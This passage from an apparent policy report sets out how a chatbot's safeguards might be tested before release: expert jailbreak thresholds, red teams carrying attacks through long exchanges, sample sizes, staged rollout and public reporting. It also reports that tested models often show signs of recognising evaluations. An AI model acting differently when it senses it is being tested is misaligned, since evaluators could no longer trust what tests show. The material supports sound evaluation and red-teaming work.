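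Expert attacks have a separate threshold, under which a universal jailbreak in a weapons field blocks the release until the developer has fixed it and a new team has failed to find another. The teams need realistic tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching a safeguard test to the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget. It describes how AISI's experts built their own software to carry an attack through a long exchange. A test with simple prompts would have missed that attack.

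One round might fit into the four working weeks that the EU Code gives as an example, since the simulated conversations can run in parallel. The clinicians' reading and the expert attacks would take most of the time. For a minor update, the developer could run 300 personas once each, which is enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of critical failures if none occurs.

If the chatbot passed, the developer would release it in stages. The developer would publish in advance how many failures it expects in the first group of users, and would stop expanding the release if there were clearly more.

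### What the public report should contain

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the exact system and its safeguards, and the budget in turns, attempts, time and money. If attacks or tasks keep succeeding more often as the budget grows, the evaluator should describe the result as a lower bound. In one set of AISI tests of cyber skills, increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

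OpenAI also wants reports to cover evaluation awareness. The research group Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of it in 52% of samples in one GPT-5.5 test, although the model had answered correctly. For the specimen protocol, the developer should publish separate failure rates for conversations with and without such signs. OpenAI's guidance does not specify how outsiders should test what a model tends to do unprompted, although much of the potential harm to users depends on that behavior.

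An international network of government evaluators makes similar recommendations in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). The network asks evaluators to give confidence intervals in almost every case, explain how people checked any automated judge, and disclose their ties to the developer.

The network advises sharing working attacks only with the developer and trusted bodies, and keeping part of the test set private so that future models can't train on it. The specimen report would therefore describe the personas in general terms and publish the number of conversations, personas and failures, the survival curves, the judge's error rate and the hours each attacking team spent. The developer would file the threshold and stopping rule with an outside body before testing starts, so that readers can check that neither changed after the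 developer saw the results.
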